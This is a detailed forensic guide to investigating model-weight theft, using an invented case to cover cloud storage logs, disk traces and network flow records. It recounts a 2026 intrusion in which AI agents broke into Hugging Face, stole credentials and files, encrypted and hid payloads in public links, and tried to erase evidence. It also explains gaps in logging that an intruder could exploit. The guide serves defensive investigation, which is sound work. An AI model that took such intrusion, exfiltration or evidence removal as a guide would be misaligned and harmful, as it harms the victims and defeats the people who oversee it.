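Compressing a model reduces how much data a thief has to send out, but they still have to read all the original weights first. In the invented case, an intruder needs all 2.0 TB of the weights to make a 250 GB copy. If they read the weights from an object store that logs reads, the log should show the full 2.0 TB, so a theft can be much easier to find in storage logs than in network records. However, an intruder who finds an existing quantized copy has less to read.

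Investigators use storage logs to work out how much of the checkpoint each account read, and then check whether a known job explains it.

### What the cloud providers log

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all leave read logging off by default. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers two logs that can record reads from its object store, S3. One comes from CloudTrail, which divides activity into management events, such as changing permissions, and data events, such as reading an object. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*, CloudTrail logs data events only if the customer turns them on, and its built-in event history never contains them. An investigator who searches that history for reads of a checkpoint will find none, even if someone read it.

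cloudonaut's *AWS CloudTrail* describes an investigation of leaked credentials that ran into this problem. The logs showed that nobody had used the credentials to change the company's infrastructure. They could not show whether anyone had downloaded sensitive data from S3, because data events were off.

When data events are on, each log entry records the user or role that made the request, login session details, the network address, the client software and the object's name. It may also record the number of bytes sent, but AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2* documents this only for "some operations", including GetObject, which downloads an object.

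The other AWS log, the server access log, has one record per request. AWS's *Log format in CloudWatch Logs* lists its fields, which include the requester, the address, the object, the bytes sent and the object's full size. The server access log has no details of the login session, so CloudTrail is better for telling apart 50 machines that share one role.

AWS delivers both logs on a best-effort basis. A server access record can arrive late, twice or not at all, and AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* warns that the log is "not meant to be a complete accounting of all requests". Losses are rare, so delivery failure could explain one missing record but not thousands. CloudTrail has a further advantage if the intruder had administrator rights, because it can digitally sign its log files, as AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3* notes. Investigators can then check whether anyone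 altered them.

Google Cloud always logs administrative changes, but its Data Access audit logs, which cover reads, are off by default. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage*, these logs do not track reads of public objects, and they omit the user's email and network address for some browser downloads. An optional detailed mode adds the request's parameters, but Google Cloud does not guarantee they will always be included.

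A company needs Google's separate usage logs to find the number of bytes sent. Google Cloud's *Usage logs & storage logs* describes them as hourly files that give the address, object and response size for every request, but not the account, so investigators have to match the two sets of logs by object, address and time.

Microsoft Azure collects storage read logs only after the customer creates a diagnostic setting that specifies where to send them. An entry names the account if the client signed in with its own identity. If the client used a shared key or a signed link, the entry has only a hash of that secret. Investigators can use the hash to group requests made with the same secret, but they need other evidence to tell who had it. Microsoft does not guarantee that every entry will arrive.

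| Log | Account | Network address | Object version | Bytes sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudTrail data events | Yes, with session details | Yes | If the request named one | For some operations, including downloads |
| AWS server access logs | Yes, without session details | Yes | If the request named one | Yes |
| Google Data Access audit logs | Yes, except for some browser downloads | Yes, with the same exception | In detailed mode, if the request named one | No |
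| Google usage logs | No | Yes | If the request's web address included one | Yes |
| Azure storage read logs | If the client used its own identity | Yes | If the request's web address included one | Yes |

None of these logs has a field for the byte range, the part of the file that the client asked for. A developer who tested both AWS logs reported this in *How can I log byte-range information of Byte-Range fetches*, a question on AWS's support forum. Developers of Apache Hadoop, a widely used system for processing large data sets, note in *s3a audit logs to publish range start/end of GET requests* that the status code 206 in the S3 log shows that a read was partial, but the log doesn't show which part was returned.

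Hadoop's software solves this by writing the range into a spare field of each request, which S3 saves in the server access log. Apache Hadoop's *Object Store Auditing* explains that the field can also hold a job number, but that any other program with the same credentials can read from S3 without supplying this information. The feature therefore helps a company document its own jobs, but investigators can't expect a thief's requests to include these details.

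### How much of each shard an account read

Investigators start by listing every object in the checkpoint, with its size, its hash and the dates when it existed. AWS offers a daily or weekly inventory of stored objects, and AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 3* covers tables that track changes to objects. Either the inventory or the tables can help investigators list files deleted since.

The list has to distinguish versions. If a training job saves every new checkpoint under the name "latest", a read on day 30 and a read on day 50 may have returned different models. The log's version field is filled in only if the client requested a specific version. Otherwise, investigators have to work out which version was current at the time of the read.

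Investigators then collect every request that returned data from any of these objects, whoever made it. Failed requests go in the intrusion timeline but do not count as reads. Investigators use request IDs to remove duplicate records and to match entries between the two AWS logs. Request IDs are better for matching than times because the logs record different times. The server access log gives the time S3 received the request. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* defines CloudTrail's time as when the request was completed. A 5 GB shard takes 40 seconds to download at 1 gigabit per second, so its two entries would be about 40 seconds apart.

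For each shard, investigators merge overlapping ranges so that they count no byte twice. If a client asked for the first 3 GB of a 5 GB shard and later for the last 3 GB, the store sent 6 GB, but the client got 5 GB of distinct data. If it asked for the first 3 GB twice, the store sent the same amount, but the client got only 3 GB of distinct data. When the log has no ranges, the sizes of the responses still set limits:

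largest single response ≤ distinct bytes read ≤ total bytes sent or shard size, whichever is smaller

In both examples, investigators without ranges would know only that the client got between 3 and 5 GB of the shard.

Response sizes can sometimes narrow this further. Download tools often fetch a large file in fixed-size pieces, and the default in Amazon's command-line tool is 8 MiB, or 8,388,608 bytes. At that size, a full download of a 5 GB shard consists of 596 whole pieces and a final one of 389,632 bytes. If the log has exactly these 597 responses for a shard, a complete download is by far the most likely explanation.

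Finally, investigators add up the distinct bytes for each account:

coverage = distinct bytes read by the account ÷ size of the checkpoint

An intruder may use several accounts. If two accounts each read 200 of the 400 shards in the invented case, they could together have read the whole checkpoint or the same half twice. Investigators should also merge the reads of all the accounts the intruder could have used, across the whole time window.

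### Why request counts mislead

Reading 2.0 TB in 8 MiB pieces takes about 238,000 requests, or 238,800 if each of the 400 shards ends with a short piece. A client that asks for whole shards needs only 400 requests to get the same data. The number of requests mostly depends on which software the client used, and the total number of bytes can mislead too:

| What the client fetched | Requests | Bytes sent | Coverage |
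|---|---|---|---|
| Every shard, whole | 400 | 2.0 TB | 100% |
| The first 100 KB of every shard | 400 | 40 MB | 0.002% |
| Every shard, in 8 MiB pieces | 238,800 | 2.0 TB | 100% |
| One shard, in 8 MiB pieces, 400 times | 238,800 | 2.0 TB | 0.25% |

The second row shows a common harmless pattern, because some tools read only the header at the start of each file to list its contents.

Ready-made searches can fail for the same reason. AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 1* includes an example query for suspicious addresses that lists only those with more than 100 requests. Someone who fetched 100 whole shards (500 GB) during the period searched would not appear. Another example query, for the most-read objects, counts only responses with status code 200. Partial reads return 206, so this query would miss all 238,800 requests for a checkpoint read in pieces. Investigators who adapt these queries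 should remove both filters and sort the results by the number of distinct shards and bytes read.

The large number of requests also helps explain why companies leave read logging off. AWS charges $0.10 per 100,000 data events, so logging one full read of the model in pieces costs about 24 cents. If a thousand servers each load the model this way once a day, the logging costs about $87,000 a year. In November 2025, AWS introduced five-minute summaries of data events for customers who don't want to process every entry (AWS, 2025). The summaries can help investigators find a burst of reading, but investigators need the individual entries to calculate coverage.

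### Removing legitimate loads

Investigators filter out routine reads by comparing the storage log with the log of the job scheduler, which assigns work to machines and records who submitted each job, when it ran and where. A read matches a job if the account, machine, time and checkpoint all agree and the job needed that much data.

The amount of data a job needs to read depends on what it does. In the invented case, a server that answers customers has to load the 2.0 TB of weights, while a job that resumes training from the 14 TB checkpoint reads far more. A training account that reads only the weights deserves a closer look, although fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) often starts from the weights alone.

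A job may split one copy of the model across several machines. If it uses eight servers, for example, each may load only an eighth of the checkpoint. Investigators should therefore add up the reads from all the machines in a job before deciding whether it loaded the whole checkpoint. They should also expect some repeated reads, because a job that crashes while loading usually starts again from the first shard.

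Labels make this matching faster. Google lets a client attach a job name to each request, and the name appears in the audit log. Hadoop's job numbers serve the same purpose at AWS. Because the client supplies the label, an intruder could copy one from a real job, so investigators should check the scheduler even when the label looks right. A request without a label is a useful lead if the company's own software always adds one.

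A matching job also doesn't prove that a read was legitimate if the intruder could submit jobs. For any job that ran at an odd time or under an account the intruder controlled, investigators should ask the employee named on the job whether they submitted it. They also have to ask about reads that match no job, since engineers sometimes load a checkpoint by hand to debug it.

### Copies that never reach a client

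In the invented case, 400 short requests could make the provider copy the whole checkpoint into another bucket (a storage container), which may belong to a different customer. AWS's example query for totaling each user's transfers counts only downloads and uploads, so it would miss these copies. Investigators should search for copy requests separately and count the full size of each copied object as read.

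Google logs every copy twice, once as a read and once as a write. For its rewrite operation, the read entry also includes the name of the destination bucket. If an outside account reads or copies an object in AWS, CloudTrail delivers the entry to both that account and the bucket's owner. A developer that logs data events can therefore see the request without the outsider's cooperation.

For replication, investigators look for the administrative log entry that shows who created or changed the replication rule. On AWS, a new rule normally applies only to objects written after the rule is created, and copying older ones takes a separate batch job. A rule created on day 40 would therefore not copy a checkpoint saved on day 10 without that job. AWS's InitiateReplication data event can help investigators identify the objects involved.

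A search for object reads will miss reads of disk snapshots. Programs can read an AWS snapshot block by block without attaching it to a machine. AWS's *Logging data events* lists these reads as data events, so CloudTrail does not log them by default either. If the intruder shared a snapshot with an outside account, the owner's CloudTrail log also has an event from when that account started to copy it, but the event does not show whether the copy finished.

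A signed link delivers the data to the client that uses it, but the account in the log may not belong to the person who downloaded the file. A program can create a link on its own machine without contacting the provider, so the provider has no record of its creation. When someone uses the link, the AWS server access log records the authentication type as "QueryString" and lists the account whose credentials signed the link. The network address the request came from is then better evidence of who has the data.

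An intruder could also make a bucket public and download from it without credentials. Google's audit logs would contain the permission change but none of the reads that followed. Investigators would need the usage logs to find those reads.

### Reads that the object store cannot show

Large training clusters often use a parallel file system, which spreads files over many storage servers so that thousands of machines can read them at once. The object store's log may show only the initial transfer into the file system. Later reads are ordinary file operations, which companies rarely log individually because there are so many. Permissions and the file system's traffic totals can narrow the list of machines that might have read the checkpoint, but they usually can't show which files each one opened.

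Storage logs also would not show an intruder copying shards cached on a server's local disk, since any evidence of the copying would be on the server itself.

Stolen credentials are harder to deal with when their rightful owner reads the same weights every day. Suppose a service account loads the invented checkpoint 50 times a day, for a total of 100 TB. One theft would raise that total by 2 percent, which is too little to notice on a graph. Investigators can instead group the requests into separate loads and subtract the ones that the scheduler explains:

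unexplained loads = loads in the storage log − loads by known jobs

If the storage log contains 51 loads of the checkpoint but the scheduler lists only 50 jobs, investigators look for the load without a matching job. The thief's requests may come from an unusual machine, use different client software or fetch the shards in a different order. This method works only if the thief requested the weights from storage instead of copying them from a real job that had already loaded them.

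### What encryption-key logs add

Logs of encryption key use can sometimes replace missing read logs. If a company manages its own keys through its cloud provider, the provider's key service has to decrypt an object's key before the object store can return the contents. AWS CloudTrail records this decryption as a management event, so it may be in the log even if data events are off. The entry shows the account, the time and usually the object.

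These entries can show that an account read a shard, but not how much of it, because reading a 100 KB header unlocks the same key as reading all 5 GB. They can also reveal gaps in the read log. If the store unlocked keys for 400 shards and the read log has requests for only 350, some of the read log is missing.

Many companies won't have this evidence. By default, AWS encrypts every new object with keys that S3 manages, and customers get no log of their use. Customers can reduce the cost of customer-managed keys by letting S3 reuse one key for many objects, but the log entries then name only the bucket. The developer in the invented case used its provider's default encryption, so it has no key log.

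### The 312-shard read in the invented case

The invented developer was logging reads, and its audit trail includes bytes sent. The trail for day 41 contains four groups of requests made with a training team credential. Three groups each cover all 400 shards and match fine-tuning jobs in the scheduler. The fourth covers only shards 1 to 312, or 1.56 TB, and matches no job.

Investigators would not have found this read from the daily totals, because the credential read 7.56 TB on day 41 and between 4 and 10 TB on other days in the surviving logs. The fourth group stood out only after they removed the three known jobs.

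All the requests in the fourth group came from one server in the training cluster over about three and a half hours, while the scheduler listed that server as idle. The server made 597 requests for each shard, 186,264 in total. For every shard, the responses were 596 pieces of 8 MiB and a shorter final one. The log doesn't record byte ranges, but no common software would produce this pattern without downloading each shard in full.

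Every member of the training team denied making the requests. One of them had stored the credential in a file on a machine that the intruder logged in to on day 38. The intruder is therefore the most likely reader, although the storage log identifies only the credential and the server.

The log proves that the object store sent 78 percent of the checkpoint, or 780 billion of its trillion weights, to a server that had no scheduled use for them. The developer can say that someone using a stolen credential accessed the checkpoint, but not yet that they copied it, because a program can read data into memory and discard it. The developer also can't tell from the log whether anything left the company, since the server that received the shards was internal.

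Lost log records are an unlikely explanation for the absence of the other 88 shards from the log. Reading those shards would have produced 52,536 requests, and random losses would have left gaps throughout the log instead of removing every request for the last 88 shards and none for the first 312. A logging failure could have removed them all at once, but entries from other accounts continue without a break through the rest of the day.

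More likely, the read stopped early, perhaps because the program crashed or the disk filled up. The intruder may also have copied the remaining shards from another source, such as a server's local cache, or read them during the first 24 days, for which no storage logs survive. The developer should therefore treat 312 shards (78 percent) as the minimum that the intruder read.

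## Looking for traces of copying and packing on machines

The storage log in the invented case shows that an idle server received 312 shards, but not whether it saved them to disk, shrank them or packed them for sending. To find out, investigators examine the server itself and the monitoring data about it.

MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attacker techniques, has separate entries for gathering data and packing it, and an intruder can do either without the other. "Data Staged" covers collecting data in one place before sending it, either on the machine where the intruder found it or on another one. "Archive Collected Data" covers compressing or encrypting the data with a standard utility, a programming library or the intruder's own code.

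OpenAI reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face downloaded a private 16 MB archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded the parts to a public dataset. The checkpoint in the invented case is 125,000 times larger, so packing it would be much easier to see on a chart of disk space or processor load.

### What packing leaves behind

The lifetimes in this table are rough, because they depend on a company's settings and on how busy the machine is:

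| Trace | What it shows | How long it usually lasts | Innocent cause | What remains after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archives and split files | Names, sizes, times and, if unencrypted, contents | Until someone deletes them | Backups, dataset preparation | Sometimes the data, until the disk reuses the space |
| Free disk space | Net amount stored on a disk, and when | Weeks in a monitoring system | Caching a model, saving a checkpoint | A matching rise in free space |
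| Process and command records | Programs, accounts and often file names | Hours or days on the machine, months in a central archive | Administrators' scripts | The deletion command, or a gap in the log |
| File-system journal | Recent changes to files and folders | Minutes to days | Any job that writes files | Traces of the deletion, until newer entries replace them |
| Container's writable layer | Files that a container created or changed | Until the system removes the container | Temporary files from any job | A marker if the file came with the container's image, otherwise nothing |
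| New bucket, disk volume or snapshot | Who created it and when | Often 90 days in the provider's log | Tests, backups, automatic scaling | A separate log entry for the deletion |
| Processor load | When the machine was working hard | Weeks in a monitoring system | Routine compression or conversion | The original measurements |

Records of free disk space are especially useful in a search for stolen weights, because few other files are as large. These records are usually kept in a separate monitoring system, so they survive if the intruder wipes the server. But they can expire quickly. Prometheus, a widely used monitoring program, keeps 15 days of data by default.

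A drop in free space shows only the net change, so it gives a minimum for how much someone wrote to the disk. An intruder who repeatedly saves 100 GB, sends it and deletes it could move 2.0 TB through a disk whose free space never falls by more than 100 GB. A counter of total bytes written would include all 2.0 TB. Linux keeps one for each disk but resets it when the machine restarts. Many solid-state drives also keep a lifetime total, which helps if someone recorded an earlier reading.

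Deleted files are sometimes recoverable. On Linux, deleting a file that a program has open removes the file's name but not its contents, and investigators can copy it until the program closes it. After that, recovery depends on whether the disk has reused the space. Solid-state drives often erase the contents before the space is reused, because many servers send them a weekly list of areas that no longer hold files.

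The file-system journal exists to repair a disk after a crash, so it holds only recent changes. It can show that someone created a series of files and later removed them, but a busy server soon overwrites those entries.

### Programs and containers

Ransomware groups, which often steal data in bulk before encrypting it, commonly pack files with WinRAR or 7-Zip and send them with Rclone or WinSCP. Finding one of these programs on a server is weak evidence of theft, since administrators use them too. The arguments the program was run with can be much more informative, because they may include the checkpoint's folder and the destination. Investigators should also search for renamed copies of these programs.

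Shell history, the list of commands that a user typed, is easy to erase and omits most of what scripts do. Linux's audit system can record every program that starts, but only if an administrator has configured it to do so. Its default settings keep about 40 MB of logs on the machine, which a busy server can fill within hours. Companies that send these records to a central archive have a much better chance of finding a command from three weeks ago.

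Investigators also check which program started the command. The security software company Elastic recommends watching for data-processing programs that unexpectedly start a shell or a download tool. It has a detection rule for AI agents that encode or split data just before using the network. Elastic warns that intruders can evade rules based on such sequences more easily than rules that detect a single result, such as a connection to an unusual destination. It also notes that an intruder's commands may appear under the account of the legitimate service they took over.

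Clusters run most jobs in isolated packages called containers, which make these traces harder to find. If a job creates a file in its own container and then deletes it, no marker remains in the container's layers. Kubernetes, the usual software for managing containers, keeps its event records for only an hour by default. Files on a shared volume outlast the container, so investigators should find out which volumes each suspicious container could use.

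Compression and conversion also take processor time. If one processor core can compress 100 MB per second, it would need about five and a half hours to compress the 2.0 TB checkpoint, but 64 cores would finish in about five minutes. A chart that averages the load over an hour could hide the shorter job. A high load on a server with no scheduled work is a better lead than the same load during training.

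Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company rebuilt its compromised nodes, and OpenAI reinstalled the systems on its own nodes. Rebuilding or reinstalling a machine erases traces of copying and packing unless someone copies the disks first.

### Why a missing staging file is weak evidence

An intruder can send out a checkpoint without first saving a copy to disk. A program can read a few megabytes from the object store, send them out and reuse the same memory for the next piece. It can also shrink the weights along the way, since many quantization methods work on one part of a model at a time. Free disk space then stays the same and there is no archive to find. An intruder with a signed link can download the checkpoint directly, without using a machine inside the company.

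Files can also exist only in memory. Linux can present part of a server's memory as an ordinary folder, and large training servers may have a terabyte or more of memory. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* describes a networking tool used in that intrusion that kept its state in memory and wrote nothing to disk. Investigators should therefore also look at charts of memory use.

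An empty search should make investigators only slightly less suspicious that a checkpoint was stolen. If half of all thieves staged the checkpoint on disk, and investigators found traces of 60 percent of those attempts, they would find traces in only 30 percent of thefts and nothing in the other 70 percent. An empty search is stronger evidence against theft if they know that the intruder could not have streamed the data, for example because the server had no network route to the outside.

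Streaming still leaves evidence in the storage log, which records the reads, and in the server's network counters, which show data arriving and leaving at about the same time.

### Records outside the victim's systems

The intruder's own machines, or services the intruder borrowed, may hold better records than the victim has. Hugging Face relied heavily on such records in July 2026. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which Schneier on Security quotes at length, explains how the company reconstructed about 17,600 actions.

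The agents had taken over a code sandbox, an online service for running programs in isolation, and used it as a base for the attack. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from this sandbox. Its investigators matched the log entries to shell commands and compared them with the company's own records from the servers under attack. They needed both sources because an attacker's log may show that a command ran but not whether it worked, and most of the agents' attempts failed.

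The agents had split, compressed and scrambled much of the data in the logs, so it was unreadable at first. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a simple scan found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators later recovered. Hatagale reports that the agents had leaked the scrambling key in their own logs. Hugging Face used an AI model, GLM-5.2, to work out the scheme and decode most of the material. It ran the model on its own servers after the commercial models it tried first refused much of the work, which resembled an attack.

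Hugging Face concluded that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which appeared to be connected to the tests they were trying to pass. Besides customer content, OpenAI says the agents downloaded four private code repositories and obtained production credentials.

The agents also read an internal database. According to noze, flow records ruled out bulk extraction from it, but *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that this finding covers only the nodes Hugging Face examined. A small transfer could also have gone unnoticed, which matters a great deal for passwords but less for model weights, because a thief has to take weights in bulk.

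The reconstruction has gaps, because Hugging Face did not decode every payload and some activity may have bypassed the sandbox. On July 12, for example, an agent used OpenAI's package server as a relay to download a private file. The sandbox's logs might not show that download, though OpenAI's records do.

Outsiders found more evidence in two public repositories where the agents had left tools and stolen files. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, describes them in *Dead Drops in Public* (2026). It cataloged 544 objects and retrieved 510 of them, but could not read many of the encrypted ones. The objects' upload times span only 8 hours and 36 minutes. The repositories contained no trace of how the agents first got in, so an investigator with only this evidence would have missed the start of the attack.

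In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reported a much larger find. The agents had stored pieces of code in almost a million links on a public link-shortening service, and the investigators reassembled more than 80,000 payloads from them. Hugging Face had not known about this list of links, which had been public for over two months, but said the payloads duplicated ones it already had.

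The 80,000 payloads do not mean that Hugging Face missed most of the attack. Payloads are pieces of code or data, not actions the agents took, and the agents constantly repeated themselves. HiddenLayer found that the agents had used one exploit against six copies of the same service within six minutes. Investigators should compare the contents of such collections before adding up their totals.

OpenAI also had its own records because it ran the agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists June 26 to July 13 as the dates in scope, a longer period than the July 7 to 13 that Fortune reported. A developer whose weights were stolen will rarely have such records from the thief, but intruders who use AI agents may leave detailed logs by accident. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data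 Theft* describes a case in which investigators recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions, including the attacker's prompts and the tools the agents used.

If the intruder used an outside account or server, investigators should ask its owner to preserve the contents immediately. They also need to allow for tampering, since an intruder can delete log entries or plant false ones. Swarm traces found that the agents at Hugging Face had tried to remove evidence. A log entry is much more convincing if it matches a record that the intruder could not change. In a weights theft, finding a complete shard with a matching hash in a staging account would prove that the shard had left the developer's systems, even if the developer's own logs were gone.

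### The missing 0.4 TB in the invented case

The invented developer's monitoring system recorded free disk space on every server once a minute. On day 41, a few minutes after the unexplained reads began, free space started to fall on the server that was making them. It fell by 0.4 TB. Six hours after the drop began, all the space came back between two readings, so a person or script probably deleted the files together. No other idle server showed a similar drop, which makes a routine update an unlikely cause.

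The disk had 1.9 TB free before the drop, so it never filled up, and the developer can rule out a full disk as the reason the read stopped at shard 312. The disk also never held all 312 shards in their original form at once, since they would have taken 1.56 TB.

The size fits a compressed copy of all 312 shards, whose 780 billion weights would take up 390 GB at 4 bits each. It also fits 80 unaltered shards, which would take up 400 GB. The intruder could have sent all 312 unaltered shards in batches, deleting earlier ones to make room for more. The total number of bytes written would help distinguish a single compressed copy from a series of batches, but the server restarted on day 50 and nobody had saved the counter.

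Investigators copied the disk on day 60, which was 19 days after the deletion. By then the journal had overwritten the relevant entries and the drive had erased the deleted files. The developer had not sent process records to its central archive, and its monitoring system did not record processor load. The chart of free space is the only trace left, either on the machine or in records about it.

The timing makes it likely that the intruder copied at least part of the checkpoint, but the developer cannot prove what the deleted files contained or tell from the chart whether the files left the server. Sending 0.4 TB within the six hours would have required an average of about 150 megabits per second, so the server's network traffic for that period is the next thing to check.

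## Bounding what left from network flow records

In the invented case, the developer's internet gateway records show that the idle server sent less than 1 GB outside the company during the six hours when its free disk space was low. If the 0.4 TB of files left through the gateway, another machine inside the company must have relayed them. The gateway does not record internal traffic, so investigators cannot follow the files from one machine to the next. They can still add up all the data sent outside the company by machines the intruder could reach, subtract the traffic they can explain, and compare the remainder, called the residual, with the size of a stolen copy.

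### How equipment makes flow records

Networks carry data in packets, usually of no more than about 1,500 bytes each. To make a flow record, a router groups packets that share five properties: the two network addresses, the two port numbers (which identify the programs at each end) and the protocol. It counts the packets and bytes in each group, notes when the first and last packets passed, and sends the result to a collector. Cisco calls its version NetFlow. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013) defines the internet standard version, IPFIX.

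Each flow record normally covers one direction, so an upload produces a large outgoing record and a small incoming one for the acknowledgements. A record gives only an average speed. Feamster (2016), in *Revealing Utilization at Internet Interconnection Points*, uses the example of a record with 1 GB over ten seconds, which averages 800 megabits per second whether the data moved steadily or in a few bursts.

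As *Flow length and size distributions in campus Internet traffic* (2018) explains, a router also sends a record whenever a set time has passed, even if the transfer is still going on. With a limit of five minutes, a six-hour upload appears as 72 records. Investigators who want only the total can add them up.

Some equipment uses sFlow instead, which leaves the grouping to the collector. According to slides from the internet standards body IETF (2002), an sFlow message contains the headers of sampled packets, the sampling rate and readings from the equipment's traffic counters.

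The big cloud providers have their own formats:

| Record | Time covered by one record | Sampling | What the byte count includes | Sign of missing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetFlow and IPFIX | Until the conversation ends or reaches a time limit | Set by the company | Usually headers and content | Jumps in the sequence number |
| sFlow | A single packet | Set by the company | Headers and content | Disagreement with traffic counters |
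| AWS | Up to 10 minutes by default, 1 minute on many machines | None documented | Apparently headers and content | A status field |
| Google Cloud | 5 seconds by default, up to 15 minutes | Always possible, at a rate that Google controls | Content only | None in the record |
| Azure | About 5 minutes for a continuing conversation | None documented | Headers and content | None in the record |

AWS's *Flow log records* does not define exactly which bytes the logs count. An example in AWS's *Flow log record examples* lists four test packets totaling 336 bytes, or 84 bytes each. That is the usual size of such a packet with its headers, which suggests that the count includes headers. Google Cloud's *VPC Flow Logs* gives a default retention of 30 days, which would cover only half of the 60-day window in the invented case.

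Microsoft's *Virtual network flow logs* explains that each update in Azure's records counts only the bytes since the previous update. In its example, a conversation totals 5,256,000 bytes but the last record counts 57,024, so an investigator who looked only at that record would miss 99 percent of the traffic.

The column names in the same example can mislead too. An outside computer opened the connection, so Azure lists that computer as the source and counts what it sent as "bytes sent". The 4.6 MB that left the customer's machine is under "bytes received". A thief who connects from outside and downloads a checkpoint would produce the same pattern, and a search limited to outbound connections would miss it. Investigators should add up all the bytes that moved outward, whoever opened the connection.

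### How much a gap could hide

Each IPFIX message carries a sequence number, which is a running count of the records sent. If two consecutive messages contain 20 records each, the count should rise by 20 between them. A rise of 50 means that 30 records never arrived. Claise and colleagues also define optional reports of how many packets and bytes the equipment ignored or failed to report, and between what times. These reports are more useful than the sequence number, because 30 lost records could represent 30 kilobytes or 30 gigabytes. A collector may discard both the sequence numbers and the reports after processing the messages, so investigators should check whether anyone kept the original messages.

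AWS marks each record with a status. NODATA means there was no traffic during the interval, so it is evidence that nothing passed. SKIPDATA means AWS skipped some records during the interval because of a capacity limit or an internal error, and a single SKIPDATA entry can stand for several lost flows. If there is no entry at all, the company may not have turned logging on for that machine, or AWS may have failed to deliver the log.

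The speed of the connection limits how much could have left during a gap. For any transfer:

time in seconds = bytes × 8 ÷ speed in bits per second

| Data sent | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole checkpoint, 2.0 TB | 44 hours | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| The 312 shards as stored, 1.56 TB | 35 hours | 3.5 hours | 21 minutes |
| The 312 shards at 4 bits per weight, 0.39 TB | 8.7 hours | 52 minutes | 5 minutes |

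These are minimum times, since packet headers add a few percent and other traffic or a slow disk can add much more. On a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a single skipped 10-minute interval could leave up to 750 GB unrecorded, compared with 75 GB for a one-minute interval. The larger figure is more than the size of the 4-bit copy and nearly half that of the unaltered shards. Unless another record covers a gap, investigators should add the most data that could have left during it to their upper bound.

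AWS also leaves some traffic out of its flow logs. Most of the exclusions listed in AWS's *Flow log limitations* are minor, such as time synchronization, but they include lookups to Amazon's own domain-name server, which an intruder can use to smuggle out data slowly. If a company runs its own domain-name server, AWS logs the lookups to that server.

### How accurate sampling is

Busy routers often inspect only one packet in every N, which saves memory and processing. Cloudflare's *Recommended sampling rate* mentions rates from 1 in 100 to 1 in 4,000. To estimate the full volume, investigators scale up what the router saw:

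estimated bytes = N × bytes in the sampled packets

Before scaling up sampled byte counts, investigators must check whether the system has already done so. Google's logs contain scaled-up estimates, but an archive of raw NetFlow records may not. At a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000, an investigator who forgot to scale would report 0.5 TB as 0.5 GB.

A thousandfold gap between the data and the estimate sounds alarming, but the error is small for large transfers. If a router picks packets at random, the number it happens to pick varies by roughly the square root of that number. About 95 percent of outcomes fall within 1.96 times this variation, so:

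95% relative error ≈ 1.96 ÷ √(number of sampled packets)

Phaal and Panchen, in *Packet Sampling Basics*, point out that the error depends on how many packets the router sampled, and not on how much traffic there was in total. Estimates for a busy network can therefore be just as accurate as those for a quiet one, even if the router samples a much smaller share of the packets. The next table assumes full packets of 1,500 bytes and a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000:

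| Amount sent | Packets | Sampled packets | 95% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 KB, such as a set of passwords | 7 | Probably none | No useful estimate |
| 16 MB | 11,000 | 11 | 60% |
| 73 GB | 49 million | 49,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 TB | 330 million | 330,000 | 0.3% |
| 2.0 TB | 1.3 billion | 1.3 million | 0.2% |

Sampled records are therefore good evidence about stolen weights, even though they can easily miss stolen passwords. Splitting a checkpoint across thousands of short connections would make little difference, because investigators can add up the sampled packets from all the connections.

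The formula gives the error for an estimate of packets. If packet sizes vary, the error for an estimate of bytes is larger by a factor of √(1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the packet sizes divided by their average. Bulk uploads consist almost entirely of full packets, so their CV is close to zero. In a mix of half 1,500-byte packets and half 60-byte ones, the error would be about 36 percent larger, rising from 0.3 percent to 0.4 percent.

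Many routers sample every Nth packet instead of choosing packets at random. *Revisiting the Issues On Netflow Sample and Export Performance* (Haddadi, Landa and colleagues, 2007) reported that nearly all routers did this. Such sampling could distort the estimate if the traffic had a repeating pattern that matched the sampling interval. A link that mixes packets from many machines is unlikely to keep such a pattern for weeks.

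Google samples twice, and the second round can cause much larger errors. The first round picks packets at a rate that falls as the physical machine gets busier. Sachs and Raz (2025), in *VPC Flow Logs*, estimate that on some of Google's busiest machines a count based on 10,000 packets can be off by 54 percent, and one based on 100 million packets by about 1 percent. The second round discards a share of the finished log entries. Customers can turn off the second round, but one of Google's two configuration interfaces keeps only half the entries by default.

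Sachs and Raz allow for the discarded entries by multiplying the packet count by the share that the customer kept. This works for traffic spread over many entries but is too optimistic for one large transfer, because discarding an entry removes all of its packets from the records. Suppose a thief sends 0.39 TB over one connection in 52 minutes. At the default interval of 5 seconds, the transfer produces about 620 entries. If Google discards half of them independently, the 95 percent error is about 8 percent. At an interval of 15 minutes, there might be only four entries, with a 1 in 16 chance that all four are discarded.

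### Subtracting the traffic with a known purpose

Once investigators trust the byte counts, the calculation is short:

residual = total outbound bytes − outbound bytes to verified destinations

Both terms on the right have errors. Errors that make the residual too small are more dangerous, because they may lead investigators to rule out a theft that happened.

#### Headers and repeated packets

A full packet contains about 1,450 bytes of content and 40 to 52 bytes of headers, so logs that count headers show around 3 percent more bytes than the files contain. If investigators take the total from these logs and subtract explained traffic measured by file size, such as a backup program's figures, the residual will be too large. For 8.9 TB of backups, the headers alone would leave a false residual of 0.24 to 0.32 TB. Google Cloud's *About VPC Flow Logs records* says that its byte counts normally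 leave out headers, so subtracting a figure that includes them would make the residual too small.

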